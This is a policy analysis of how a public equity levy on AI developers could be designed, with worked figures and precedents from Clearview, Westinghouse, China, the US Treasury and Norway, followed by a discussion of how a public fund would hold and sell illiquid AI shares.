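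Suppose a founder owes a wealth tax of 1 percent a year. After one year, the state's notional interest is 1 percent of his holding. If each year's claim applies only to the share he has left, the interest reaches about 9.6 percent after ten years. If he then sold the holding for $10 billion, the state would receive $956 million, and if he sold it for $1 billion, the state would receive $96 million. Nobody would have needed an appraisal during those years. If the business failed, the state would get nothing.

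ULTRA covers partial sales. If the state had a 5 percent interest and the founder sold a fifth of his holding for $2 billion, he would pay $100 million and the state would keep its 5 percent interest in the rest. The Clearview claim had no such rule, so the founders could have sold some of their own stock privately without triggering a payment.

The main difference is that shareholders owe an ULTRA on their own holdings, while the company owes an equity levy. The state has to track each shareholder's ULTRA, and a shareholder who never sells can put off payment for a very long time. A claim on the company needs only one account per company. It also covers pension funds, foreign investors and others whom a tax on billionaires would miss. An equity levy could usefully borrow the ULTRA's way of giving the state an exact share of the proceeds without a vote, a board seat or a valuation. Supporters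 who want public influence over AI would see the lack of control as a serious defect.

### Which events trigger payment

A trigger that covers only the usual kind of listing is too narrow. Schaack describes Clearview's trigger as an *underwritten* initial public offering, in which banks buy the new shares and resell them. In 2018 Spotify went public through a direct listing, in which existing shares began to trade and the company sold none. A company that owed a levy only at an underwritten offering could list directly and argue that it owed nothing. The safer trigger is the first day any of the company's shares trade on an exchange.

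The definition of a sale needs equally broad wording. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, and agreed to pay a reported $650 million, mostly to license its models. Inflection remained independent, and its investors got money much as they would have in a takeover, but a claim triggered by a merger or a sale of substantially all assets might not have covered the deal. The law should therefore treat an AI developer as sold if it grants an exclusive licence, or if it grants any licence and most of its research staff leave as part of the deal.

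The Westinghouse agreement goes further by letting the government require a listing if its interest has vested by January 2029 and Westinghouse would probably list at $30 billion or more. The government has not needed to do so thus far. Westinghouse filed confidentially for an offering in July 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Cameco announces IPO plan for Westinghouse* (2026), but had not yet listed when the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette published *Westinghouse is adding more fuel to a nuclear revival ahead of IPO* (2026) in late October. Cameco's announcement leaves open what happens if the owners list before the government's interest vests, which any conditional claim should settle.

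A levy probably does not need the power to force a listing. Westinghouse's owners agreed to that power as part of a bargain, and bankers can argue for months about whether a company would be worth $30 billion. A legislature can achieve most of the same result by ordering the company to issue the shares on a fixed date, whether or not it has listed.

### The price at a listing

A claim to cash or to a fixed dollar sum requires a share price, which can change substantially within a day. On Anthropic's first day of trading, a cash claim to 5 percent of the company would have cost about $75 billion at the offer price of $83, $88 billion at the closing price and $104 billion at the day's high.

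Using the offer price is simple, but the company negotiates that price with its banks. If Anthropic had set its price 10 percent lower, it and its selling shareholders would have lost about $8.1 billion on the $81.3 billion of stock they sold. A 5 percent cash levy would have fallen by $7.5 billion, nearly offsetting that loss, and a 10 percent levy would have fallen by $15 billion. Underpricing is profitable whenever the levy takes a larger fraction of the company than the offering sells, and offerings by large AI developers may sell only a small fraction.

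An average of market prices is harder to influence. The usual method is to divide the money spent on the shares over a set period by the number of shares traded. If 100 million shares trade at $110 on one day and 300 million at $90 on the next, this average is $95, not $100, because more shares traded at the lower price. The period could run from the 11th to the 30th day of trading, to leave out the excitement of the first days.

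Even then, most shares would still be under a lock-up, and managers could publish bad news during the pricing window and hold good news until the day after. A longer window would make both tactics less effective but would expose the fund to more ordinary market movements. The problem is worst for a fixed dollar sum payable in stock, because the company must issue more shares if the price falls, and traders who expect this may sell in advance. The best argument for claiming a percentage of the shares instead is that it avoids these problems.

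### Ten percent of what?

China has collected shares for a public fund at listings, although mainly from shareholders that the state already owned. In June 2001 the government ordered state-controlled companies to sell state shares equal to 10 percent of the money raised whenever they offered stock to the public. The proceeds went to the National Social Security Fund, a reserve for future pensions. Share prices in Shanghai fell by about 30 percent in four months. Investors feared a large supply of state shares, although the sales were probably not the only cause of the fall. The government suspended the rule for domestic listings that October.

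In June 2009 China replaced the sales with transfers. When a company listed on a domestic exchange, its state shareholders had to give the fund shares equal to 10 percent of the number sold in the offering. The fund accepted any existing restriction on selling those shares and extended it by three years, which addressed the fear that too many shares would reach the market at once. In late 2017 the government adopted a broader plan to transfer 10 percent of the state's equity in many of its companies, whether or not they were about to list.

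The precedent shows that a fund can receive stock as a routine part of a listing. It only weakly supports a levy on private owners, because the Chinese state was largely transferring assets to itself. The shares also came from particular existing holders, so private investors were not diluted.

The Chinese formula takes 10 percent of the shares sold, which is far less than 10 percent of the company. If a company with 900 million shares sells 100 million new ones, the formula produces 10 million shares, or 1 percent of the total. Applied to the 956 million new shares in Anthropic's offering, it would have produced stock worth about $7.9 billion, compared with $75 billion for 5 percent of the company. A company could also owe less by listing with a tiny offering, and would owe nothing if it listed directly without issuing new shares. A levy should therefore count all of a company's shares when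 trading begins, including those issuable under options and convertible notes.

### Dilution before the payout

The Clearview claim rested on a fixed number of shares, so issuing shares to later investors would have reduced its percentage. Two funding rounds that each sold a fifth of the company in new shares would have cut the class's 23 percent to 14.7 percent. The parties tried to protect the class by requiring Clearview to treat the claim no less favourably than the founders' shares, on the theory that founders look after their own interests.

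Schaack doubts that this is enough. New investors in a start-up usually demand preferred shares that rank ahead of both the class's shares and the founders'. Suppose investors pay $100 million for a quarter of the company in preferred shares with a standard preference, and the company later sells for $150 million. The investors take their $100 million first, and a class with 23 percent of the common shares gets $11.5 million of the remaining $50 million. If the investors had bought common shares instead, the class would have received almost $26 million. The founders would lose the same proportion, so the class could not object under the clause.

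Founders can also recover in ways the class cannot. They could accept the investors' terms in return for a large award of new stock. An award of 10 percent of the company would reduce the class's stake from 23 to 20.7 percent, even though the company still treated every share alike.

Schaack recommends stronger protection, such as free extra shares that keep the class at exactly 23 percent, or a limit on new issues. A deferred levy can get the same result more simply if its percentage is measured at the payout. If the company is sold, the law should give the fund 5 percent of everything that shareholders of all classes receive. Otherwise, new preferences could still leave the fund with very little.

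### Information, a final date and a fallback

A fund that owns no shares yet has none of a shareholder's rights to information, so the law has to provide them. The settlement master's rights in the Clearview case are a good start. The fund needs at least two more, because an AI developer can file confidentially for a listing, as OpenAI did in June 2026, and agree to a merger before the public hears of it. The company should tell the fund about a confidential filing the same day, and about any sale or merger at least 30 days before completion. It should also send a yearly register of everyone entitled to shares. Fund staff would then have valuable confidential information, so insider trading rules would have to cover them.

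Without a final date, a company could owe the levy indefinitely. Clearview's master had until September 2027 to demand cash, four years after the date used to measure the stake, and the US government can require a Westinghouse listing only if its interest vests by January 2029. But in both cases someone has to act in time. The Clearview objectors feared that the master might let the cash option lapse in the hope of a large payout later. Hamilton noted that the class could then get nothing if the company collapsed. He thought the master should probably take the cash if no other payment had arrived by the deadline.

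A choice like this would be even harder for a public fund, since its managers would face political blame either way. A levy should therefore have an automatic fallback. One option is a share of revenue, which is harder to hide than profit, and an AI developer may have no profit for years. But that share would be owed regardless of costs. At the 44 percent margin that PitchBook estimated for Anthropic, a 17 percent charge would have taken almost two-fifths of what was left after direct costs. A company that had just failed to list for lack of money would struggle to pay it.

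Issuing shares would be better. On the final date, the fund would receive 5 percent of every class, and no one would need to pay cash or value the company. Owners would gain little by delaying a listing or sale past that date, because they would give up the same percentage and still have no public market for their remaining shares.

### A model set of terms

The following terms would suit a 5 percent levy on an AI developer. The five-year deadline is a matter of judgement. It leaves time for several funding rounds and a listing, but not for many changes of government.

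| Term | Rule |
|---|---|
| What the company owes at a listing | New shares amounting to 5% of all shares when trading begins |
| What the fund receives in a sale | 5% of everything paid to shareholders of all classes |
| Triggers | First trading on any exchange in the world, a change of control, a sale or exclusive licence of most of the business, or a winding-up |
| Price, if the law permits cash | Average market price, weighted by volume, from the 11th to the 30th trading day |
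| Dilution | None before the payout, and the same as other shareholders afterwards |
| Dividends and buybacks before the payout | $5 to the fund for every $95 to shareholders |
| Information | Yearly accounts and share register, terms of private share sales, and notice of filings and mergers |
| Final date | Five years after the law takes effect |
| Fallback | Automatic issue of 5% of every class of share |

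*Partial sales.* If the claim pays out only when most of the business is sold, a company could avoid the trigger by selling the business in pieces. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion sells one division for $200 billion and another for $300 billion, then pays the $500 billion to its owners. The remaining company is worth $500 billion, and a 5 percent claim on it is worth $25 billion instead of $50 billion. Treating every small sale as a trigger would be a nuisance and is unnecessary, because the claim keeps its value as long as the money stays in the company. When the money leaves, the rule on dividends and buybacks collects the other $25 billion.

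That rule fails if the buyer pays too little. If the founders' own firm bought the $300 billion division for $100 billion, the fund would lose $10 billion even though the company paid no dividend. The law should require an independent valuation whenever insiders are on both sides of a large sale.

*Dividends.* Owners can take cash out of a company without calling it a dividend. A company might lend its founder $20 billion and forgive the loan after the listing, or pay inflated fees to a business the founder owns. The loan alone would reduce the value of a 5 percent claim by $1 billion. The law could treat loans to large shareholders as dividends until the shareholders repay them, and could also treat any fee above a market rate as a dividend.

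The Westinghouse terms, as Cameco describes them, have a subtler gap, because they can deduct the same $17.5 billion twice. The government receives 20 percent of distributions only after the first $17.5 billion, and the warrant also deducts $17.5 billion from the listing value. If the owners took out $17.5 billion and then listed the company at $30 billion, the warrant would be worth $2.5 billion. If Westinghouse instead stayed private and distributed another $30 billion in cash, the government would receive $6 billion. Cameco expected the parties to negotiate fuller agreements, which could correct this by deducting the $17.5 billion only once.

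*Mergers into a listed parent.* xAI reached the stock market only as part of SpaceX, so a claim triggered only by xAI's own listing would never have paid out. The model terms treat such a merger as a change of control, but the fund might receive stock in the parent at a price insiders had set.

Suppose an AI company worth $200 billion merges into a parent worth $1.8 trillion. The fund's 5 percent is worth $10 billion, or half a percent of the combined group. If the merger terms value the AI company at only $100 billion, the fund's stock is worth about $5.3 billion. Other investors in the AI company would normally oppose those terms, but someone who controls both companies and owns a similar fraction of each loses little. An independent appraiser should therefore set the fund's share in any merger between companies under common control. The same rule should apply if the parent is already listed.

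*Listings abroad.* A trigger tied to registration with the American market regulator would miss a listing in London or Hong Kong, so the model terms cover any exchange. A company could still avoid the trigger by creating a foreign parent, swapping its shareholders' stock for shares in the parent and listing the parent instead. American tax law has a rule for similar share swaps. It generally treats the foreign parent as an American company if the American company's former owners hold at least 80 percent of the parent because of the swap and the group does little business in the parent's home country. A levy could copy that test or simply make the foreign parent inherit the claim.

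Collecting from an uncooperative foreign parent would still be difficult, since an American court cannot easily make it issue shares. The government could instead hold the American subsidiary liable for the cash value, and a developer with its data centers, staff and largest customers in the United States would find it hard to avoid paying. A company that had moved all of these abroad before the trigger could probably avoid the levy, but the move would usually cost far more than 5 percent of its shares are worth.

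## Holding and selling shares that have no ready market

After a company issues the levied shares, the fund may be unable to sell them for years. Such shares are illiquid, meaning that their owner cannot sell them quickly for close to their estimated value. The fund could sell a share in Alphabet in seconds, but to sell one in OpenAI, it would have to find a buyer, agree on a price and usually get the company's permission.

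### What stands in the way of a sale

Unlisted companies restrict transfers because they want to choose their shareholders and keep their accounts private. Before its listing, Anthropic warned holders against any sale it had not approved, according to Forge's *Anthropic IPO*, and the Forge marketplace handles trades only with the explicit approval of the company whose shares are being sold. Some trading does take place, and MSCI's *Private Company Insights* (2026) ranked Anthropic second to OpenAI among the ten most active unlisted companies in August. But a company that approves small sales by its staff might not approve a $20 billion sale by the government.

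Many companies also have a right of first refusal. If the fund agreed to sell $5 billion of shares to a pension fund, the fund would first have to offer them to the company at the same price, and often to the existing investors after that. These insiders know the business better than the pension fund does and will buy the shares if the price is low, so the pension fund would get them mainly when it had offered too much. A careful buyer would therefore bid less or not bid at all.

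The U.S. Senate bill overrides a company's charter so that the company must issue the levied shares, but it does not clearly override restrictions on selling them. The fund could therefore receive half of a company and still need the company's consent to sell any of it. The law should exempt the fund from such restrictions, except perhaps those on sales to competitors or foreign governments.

Having too little or too much information about a company could also make it hard for the fund to sell its shares. An ordinary minority holder of unlisted shares may see only brief yearly accounts, and potential buyers see even less. The bill would give the fund the information it needs by putting its representatives on company boards. But a fund whose directors know about an unannounced model or a failed training run generally cannot trade on that knowledge, so it could sell only at certain times unless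 it kept the staff who sell shares separate from the staff who deal with boards.

### A few holdings in one industry

A fund that owned shares in many unrelated companies could usually sell something at a good price. An AI fund would own a few large stakes whose values depend on many of the same things, such as the price of chips and the demand for AI. On November 24, 2026, Anthropic fell 9 percent while the data-center companies CoreWeave and Nebius each fell about 8 percent (Moadel, 2026, *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target*). Such shares do not always move together, though, and a day earlier Anthropic slid while AI infrastructure shares surged (Moadel, 2026, *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles*).

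A standard formula shows how much the fund would gain from owning several such companies. If it holds equal stakes in *n* companies, each with volatility σ and with a correlation of ρ between any two, the volatility of the whole fund is

σ × √((1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*)

If the fund holds equal stakes in five companies, each with a volatility of 60 percent a year, and their returns are uncorrelated, the fund's volatility is 27 percent. With a correlation of 0.7 it is 52 percent, and even holding a hundred such companies would reduce it only to about 50 percent, so the fund can become much safer only by selling AI shares and buying something else.

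### The payout rule in the Senate bill

The bill would let Congress spend 5 percent of the fund's average month-end market value for the fiscal year, minus the cost of running the fund. It states that no payout "shall require the sale or other disposition" of the shares. The bill does not forbid sales, but the fund could keep all its holdings and still owe a payment based on their total value.

If the fund held $500 billion of unlisted shares and nothing else, the payout would be $25 billion a year, or about $74 for each of 340 million people. If the companies paid no dividends, the fund would have no money for the payout or for its commissioners' costs, which must also come from the fund.

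The fund would also hold some listed shares, and a few of the companies covered by the bill pay dividends. But large technology companies rarely pay dividends close to 5 percent of their value. If half of the fund were invested in companies with a 1 percent dividend, the income would cover a tenth of the fund's 5 percent payout.

Outdated prices are another problem. The Treasury is required to revalue unlisted shares only once a year, so the month-end figures may all be the same estimate. If the fund's shares were valued at $500 billion for eleven months and a new funding round then halved their value, the average would still be $479 billion. The payout would be $24 billion, almost 10 percent of the shares' new value.

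Alaska uses the same 5 percent for its Permanent Fund but applies it to the fund's average value over five years. If a $500 billion fund doubled for a single year, the payout under the Senate bill would rise from $25 billion to $50 billion and then fall back. With a five-year average, it would rise only to $30 billion. A more important difference is that Alaska's fund mostly owns assets it can sell.

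### Selling shares to pay for it

In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, the tax scholar Avi-Yonah questions whether the levy would keep raising revenue. AI companies do not usually pay dividends, so the government would have to sell shares to raise money. Each sale would reduce its stake, so "ultimately there may be no revenue left". He still wants the government to have more control over AI companies than Bearer-Friend and Polcz propose, and he sees regulation as the levy's main advantage.

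The objection is right that the fund's percentage of the company would fall, but it is too pessimistic about how much money the fund would have. If the fund sells 5 percent of its remaining shares every year, it will have about 60 percent of its original shares after ten years (0.95¹⁰). A 50 percent stake would shrink to about 30 percent, assuming the company issues no new shares. The value of the stake also depends on the share price. The table starts with $500 billion of shares and assumes that the fund sells at the end of each year for the full market price.

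| Yearly change in share price | Paid out over ten years | Value of the remaining shares |
|---|---|---|
| Falls 10% | $123 billion | $104 billion |
| No change | $201 billion | $299 billion |
| Rises 10% | $338 billion | $776 billion |

If the price rises by about 5.3 percent a year, the fund can sell on this schedule indefinitely without reducing the total value of its remaining shares, but it will lose influence as its stake shrinks. Supporters who want a public voice in the boardroom therefore have more reason to worry about sales than those who mainly want the money.

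The table is too optimistic for unlisted shares, because a buyer would probably demand a discount. At a 20 percent discount, the fund would have to sell 6.25 percent of its shares each year to raise 5 percent of their value, and would have 52 percent left after ten years.

Avi-Yonah considers two other ways to raise the money. The government could collect more shares every year, but he finds this strange in years when a company has no profits, and it could eventually leave private shareholders with nothing. The government could also use a "golden share", a share with extra powers, to force the company to pay a dividend.

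A forced dividend would be expensive, because the company has to pay all its shareholders at the same rate. To give the fund 5 percent of the value of its stake, the company must pay out 5 percent of the company's total value, whether the fund owns half the company or a twentieth. For OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, that is $62.5 billion a year, more than three times the $20 billion it was struggling to raise from investors in December 2026. A company in that position would borrow or sell new shares to pay its existing owners.

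### Borrowing against the shares

Bearer-Friend and Polcz had already suggested an alternative in 2025, in which the fund would keep the shares and borrow against them. They oppose auctioning the shares because the government would lose the influence that comes with them.

Borrowing works well while the shares rise. A fund with $500 billion of shares that borrows $25 billion at the end of each year, at 5 percent interest added to the debt, owes $138 billion after five years. If the shares have grown by 10 percent a year, they are worth $805 billion, which leaves $667 billion after subtracting the debt. Selling $25 billion of shares each year instead would have left $653 billion, so borrowing leaves the fund $14 billion better off and lets it keep all of its votes.

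If the share price instead stays level for five years and then falls by 60 percent, the fund's shares are worth $200 billion. The fund still owes $138 billion, so only $62 billion belongs to the public. A fund that had sold shares would have $150 billion and no debt.

The lender may also force a sale. Loans against shares usually limit the debt to a fraction of the shares' value. If the limit is half, the fund in this example has to sell $76 billion of shares to meet it, more than a third of what it owns, just after the price has collapsed. There might not be buyers for anywhere near that amount of unlisted shares.

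Even a large listed company's share price can move fast enough to matter. A loan equal to half of Anthropic's first-day closing price of about $97 would have been more than 58 percent of the share price three trading days later, when the shares had fallen below their $83 offer price.

Lenders to the fund would face the same obstacles as buyers. If a company can block a transfer, a lender cannot be sure of selling the shares after a default, so it will lend less or charge more. Borrowing against unlisted shares therefore only postpones the need for a market.

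The Treasury could avoid these lenders by borrowing on the government's own credit. Nobody would demand repayment when AI shares fell, and the interest rate would be lower. But the payments to citizens would then come from ordinary public debt, which the government could issue without a levy. The shares would only give taxpayers a possible way to repay it. Borrowing $25 billion a year would add little to a federal deficit that was about $1.8 trillion in 2025. Borrowing the $350 billion a year implied by Sanders's estimate of a $7 trillion fund would increase that deficit by almost a fifth. The bill gives the fund no power to borrow.

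### Paying out only what comes in

A safer rule would tie payouts to the cash the fund receives from dividends, sales and takeovers. For example, the fund might hold $500 billion of unlisted shares for four years, then sell $100 billion of one company's stock when that company lists in the fifth year.

| Rule | First four years | Fifth year | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the fund's value | $25 billion a year, with no cash to pay it | $25 billion | Continues at 5% of value |
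| All cash as it arrives | Nothing | $100 billion | Nothing until the next sale |
| 5% of a cash reserve | Nothing | $5 billion | About $5 billion a year |

Paying out everything at once would give each person about $294 in one year and perhaps nothing for several years after. It would also tempt politicians to sell shares before elections. The reserve is better because its payments are steady and the fund can invest the rest. But $5 billion is only about $15 a person, and the public would wait four years to receive it. A fund that pays so little would have few defenders if Congress wanted to abolish it.

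Congress could start with a small reserve from general taxation and let the fund repay it from its first share sales. This is still public borrowing, but Congress would set the amount in advance, and the amount would not grow when investors became more enthusiastic about AI.

### How other public investors cope

Norway mostly avoids unlisted companies. Its oil fund, the Government Pension Fund Global, is worth roughly $2 trillion and may buy shares in an unlisted company only if the company's board has said it intends to seek a listing. The fund may also put up to 7 percent of its money into unlisted property and up to 2 percent into unlisted renewable energy projects. In 2023 the central bank, which manages the fund, asked to build up a broader portfolio of unlisted shares worth 3 to 5 percent of the fund. The government refused in 2024. Norway also limits the fund to 10 percent of the votes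 in any one listed company, so the fund could not hold the stake the Senate bill would create.

Even an intended listing may never happen. In 2012 the Norwegian fund paid about $300 million for a stake in the owner of Formula One, which was preparing to list in Singapore. The owner postponed the listing and never went ahead. The fund exited its investment when the American company Liberty Media bought Formula One in a deal that closed in 2017. A patient investor with a small stake could wait five years, but that wait would be too long for a fund that had promised yearly payments from its stake.

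During the financial crisis, the US Treasury invested about $205 billion in 707 banks, many of them small and unlisted, through its Capital Purchase Program of 2008 and 2009. It bought preferred shares with an annual dividend of 5 percent for five years and 9 percent after that. At unlisted banks it also took extra preferred shares, equal to 5 percent of its investment, for a nominal price. The Treasury therefore earned income without selling the shares, although many of the weaker banks missed payments. If a bank missed six quarterly dividends, the Treasury could appoint two directors.

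From 2012 the Treasury auctioned many of the stakes that banks had not bought back. The first auction covered preferred shares in six banks and raised about $362 million for shares with a face value of $411 million, or 88 cents on the dollar. These six banks had listed common stock, so buyers could study their accounts. Stakes in smaller, unlisted banks were harder to sell. Some banks bought their own shares at a discount in the auctions. The program as a whole still brought in about $227 billion, more than the Treasury had invested.

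The Treasury's experience shows that a government can manage and sell hundreds of unlisted stakes. But that experience is a weak guide to an AI levy, because the Treasury had paid cash and could demand a dividend in return. A levy could also specify shares with a fixed dividend, but a company with large losses would struggle to pay it, and the fund would be more like a lender than an owner.

Britain's Future Fund is a closer match for young companies that pay no dividends. During the pandemic it lent £1.14 billion to 1,190 start-ups, alongside at least as much from private investors. Many of the loans turned into shares at later funding rounds. Many of the companies have since failed, which is normal for start-ups, but the government had spread that risk over more than a thousand of them, while an AI fund would have perhaps a few dozen.

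The British loan terms address transfer restrictions by letting the government sell its holdings without a company's consent if the buyer is an institutional investor acquiring the government's interests in at least ten of the companies. This lets the state sell in bulk while protecting a start-up from a sale aimed at it alone. An AI levy could copy this rule with a lower minimum, such as three, but a buyer for three large AI stakes would need an enormous amount of money.

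American public pension funds already have indirect stakes in AI developers. Hornstein, in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*, reported that some of the biggest public plans stood to profit from Anthropic long before any sovereign wealth fund existed. Pension funds usually invest in such companies through venture capital funds, whose managers choose the shares and decide when to sell them.

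The managers charge for this, usually a fifth of the profit. If a venture fund buys $500 million of shares that grow to $5 billion, its manager keeps $900 million, and a pension fund that supplied a tenth of the money receives $410 million instead of $500 million. The pension fund also chose at the start how much to risk, usually a small fraction of its assets, and it can pay pensions from its other investments until the shares are sold. An AI fund could hire similar managers to sell its shares, but it would have no other investments to rely on.

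### What happens to the shares at a listing

A listing solves much of the problem, though slowly. When the fund's preferred shares convert into common shares, the fund loses its liquidation preferences and any separate votes attached to the preferred class, but it then holds the same shares that the public trades.

Nonvoting shares may also become easier to sell. According to Anthropic's October registration statement, its nonvoting Class N shares generally convert into voting Class A shares when the holder transfers them to an unaffiliated party. A fund with Class N shares could therefore sell them to buyers who want Class A stock.

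Anthropic's initial public offering came to only 8.4 percent of its 13.4 billion outstanding shares, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), or about 6 percent if the total includes shares promised to employees and noteholders. Almost all other shareholders had to wait to sell, because the final prospectus releases their shares in stages.

| Date | Additional shares that holders may sell |
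|---|---|
| First day of trading | Up to 315 million, held by staff, officers and directors other than the founders |
| December 15, 2026 | Up to 303 million |
| January 5, 2027 | Up to 303 million |
| January 19, 2027 | Up to 353 million |
| February 2, 2027 | Up to 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion |

Further releases follow about every two weeks after each earnings report until holders can sell everything. The agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares, including those that employees and noteholders have yet to receive. The schedule is unusually long, since lock-ups customarily last 180 days. The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day* cited a report that the company was considering longer lock-ups.

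MarketWatch warns that all this stock could push the price down as it becomes available. But the dates are public, so traders can account for them in advance. Studies of earlier listings have generally found that prices fell by an average of only 1 to 3 percent around the end of a lock-up. A government stake could have a larger effect because of its size, and because traders would not know whether politicians were about to order a sale.

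A 5 percent stake in Anthropic would be about 900 million shares, almost as many as the 980 million in the offering before the banks used their option. By February 2, holders as a group will have been free to sell about a tenth of the shares under lock-up. On the same terms, the fund could have sold about 90 million shares by then, worth $7.5 billion at the offer price. Until it could sell, it would bear every change in the price. A 5 percent stake lost about $13 billion in value between the first day's close and November 24, when the price fell below $83.

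### Selling in stages

The Treasury's sale of its Citigroup shares is a good model for selling shares after the lock-up ends. By 2010 the Treasury owned 7.7 billion shares, about 27 percent of the company. It announced that it would sell them gradually and gave Morgan Stanley instructions for each stage. Morgan Stanley sold about 5.3 billion shares on the open market between April and early December, and the Treasury then sold the remaining 2.4 billion in a single offering at $4.35 each. The sales were easier because Citigroup was already one of the most heavily traded stocks in the world.

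An AI fund could sell a twentieth of its original stake every three months for five years. With a 5 percent stake in a $1.5 trillion company, it would sell $3.75 billion a quarter. If investors trade $10 billion of the company's shares on an ordinary day, that is about 0.6 percent of all trading. With a 50 percent stake, it would sell $37.5 billion a quarter, which is about 6 percent of trading and almost half of what Anthropic raised in its record offering. Buyers could probably absorb those sales, but the price would fall more than with the smaller stake.

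Securities law could make the larger sale much slower. Under the usual exemption from registration, a holder that controls a company may sell no more in any three months than 1 percent of the shares outstanding or an average week's trading, whichever is greater. A fund with half of the votes might well count as controlling the company. In the example, a week's trading is $50 billion, so the limit would not restrict the sale, but it could if trading were thin. The fund can avoid the limit if the company registers the shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which the levy should require.

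### What the fund should decide before the listing

The fund should first decide whether to sell any shares in the offering. According to The Standard, some of Anthropic's existing holders sold almost $2 billion of shares alongside the company, while no existing holders sold in the SpaceX or Cerebras listings. A small sale would give the fund its first cash and help pay its running costs, but a large one would compete with the company for buyers while the company was trying to raise money.

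The fund also needs a position on the lock-up, a contract it may never have signed if it received its shares by law. If the fund were free to sell 900 million shares on the first day, the banks would probably demand a lower offer price to protect their clients, which would hurt the fund and the other shareholders. The fund should accept the same restrictions as other large holders but refuse stricter ones. The law could set this rule in advance so that the company could not use the lock-up to keep the government from selling for years.

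The fund should publish its sales schedule and the smallest stake it intends to keep before trading begins. A schedule protects it from the accusation that officials sold because they knew about a coming regulation or bad results. It also limits the damage from bad timing, since no one can know whether the first month's price is high or low. The fund should be able to pause sales in a market panic, but only under conditions it has published, or each pause will look like a political decision.

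The minimum stake the fund must keep depends on what the levy is for. A fund meant to pay citizens could eventually sell all its AI shares and buy a broad mix of investments. A fund meant to influence AI companies has to keep enough shares for its votes to matter, or rely on a board seat that the law guarantees however few shares it holds. Bearer-Friend and Polcz want both money and influence, so their fund would probably have to sell part of its stake and keep the rest.

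Finally, the fund has to invest the proceeds. The Senate bill refers to the part of the tax code under which federal trust funds invest spare cash in US government debt, and it does not expressly allow the fund to buy shares in other industries. Government debt suits the money needed for the next few years' payments. But if the fund moved most of its money there, it would earn about 4 percent interest, less than the 5 percent it is meant to pay out under the bill. Congress should therefore let the fund invest the rest in a broad index of shares.
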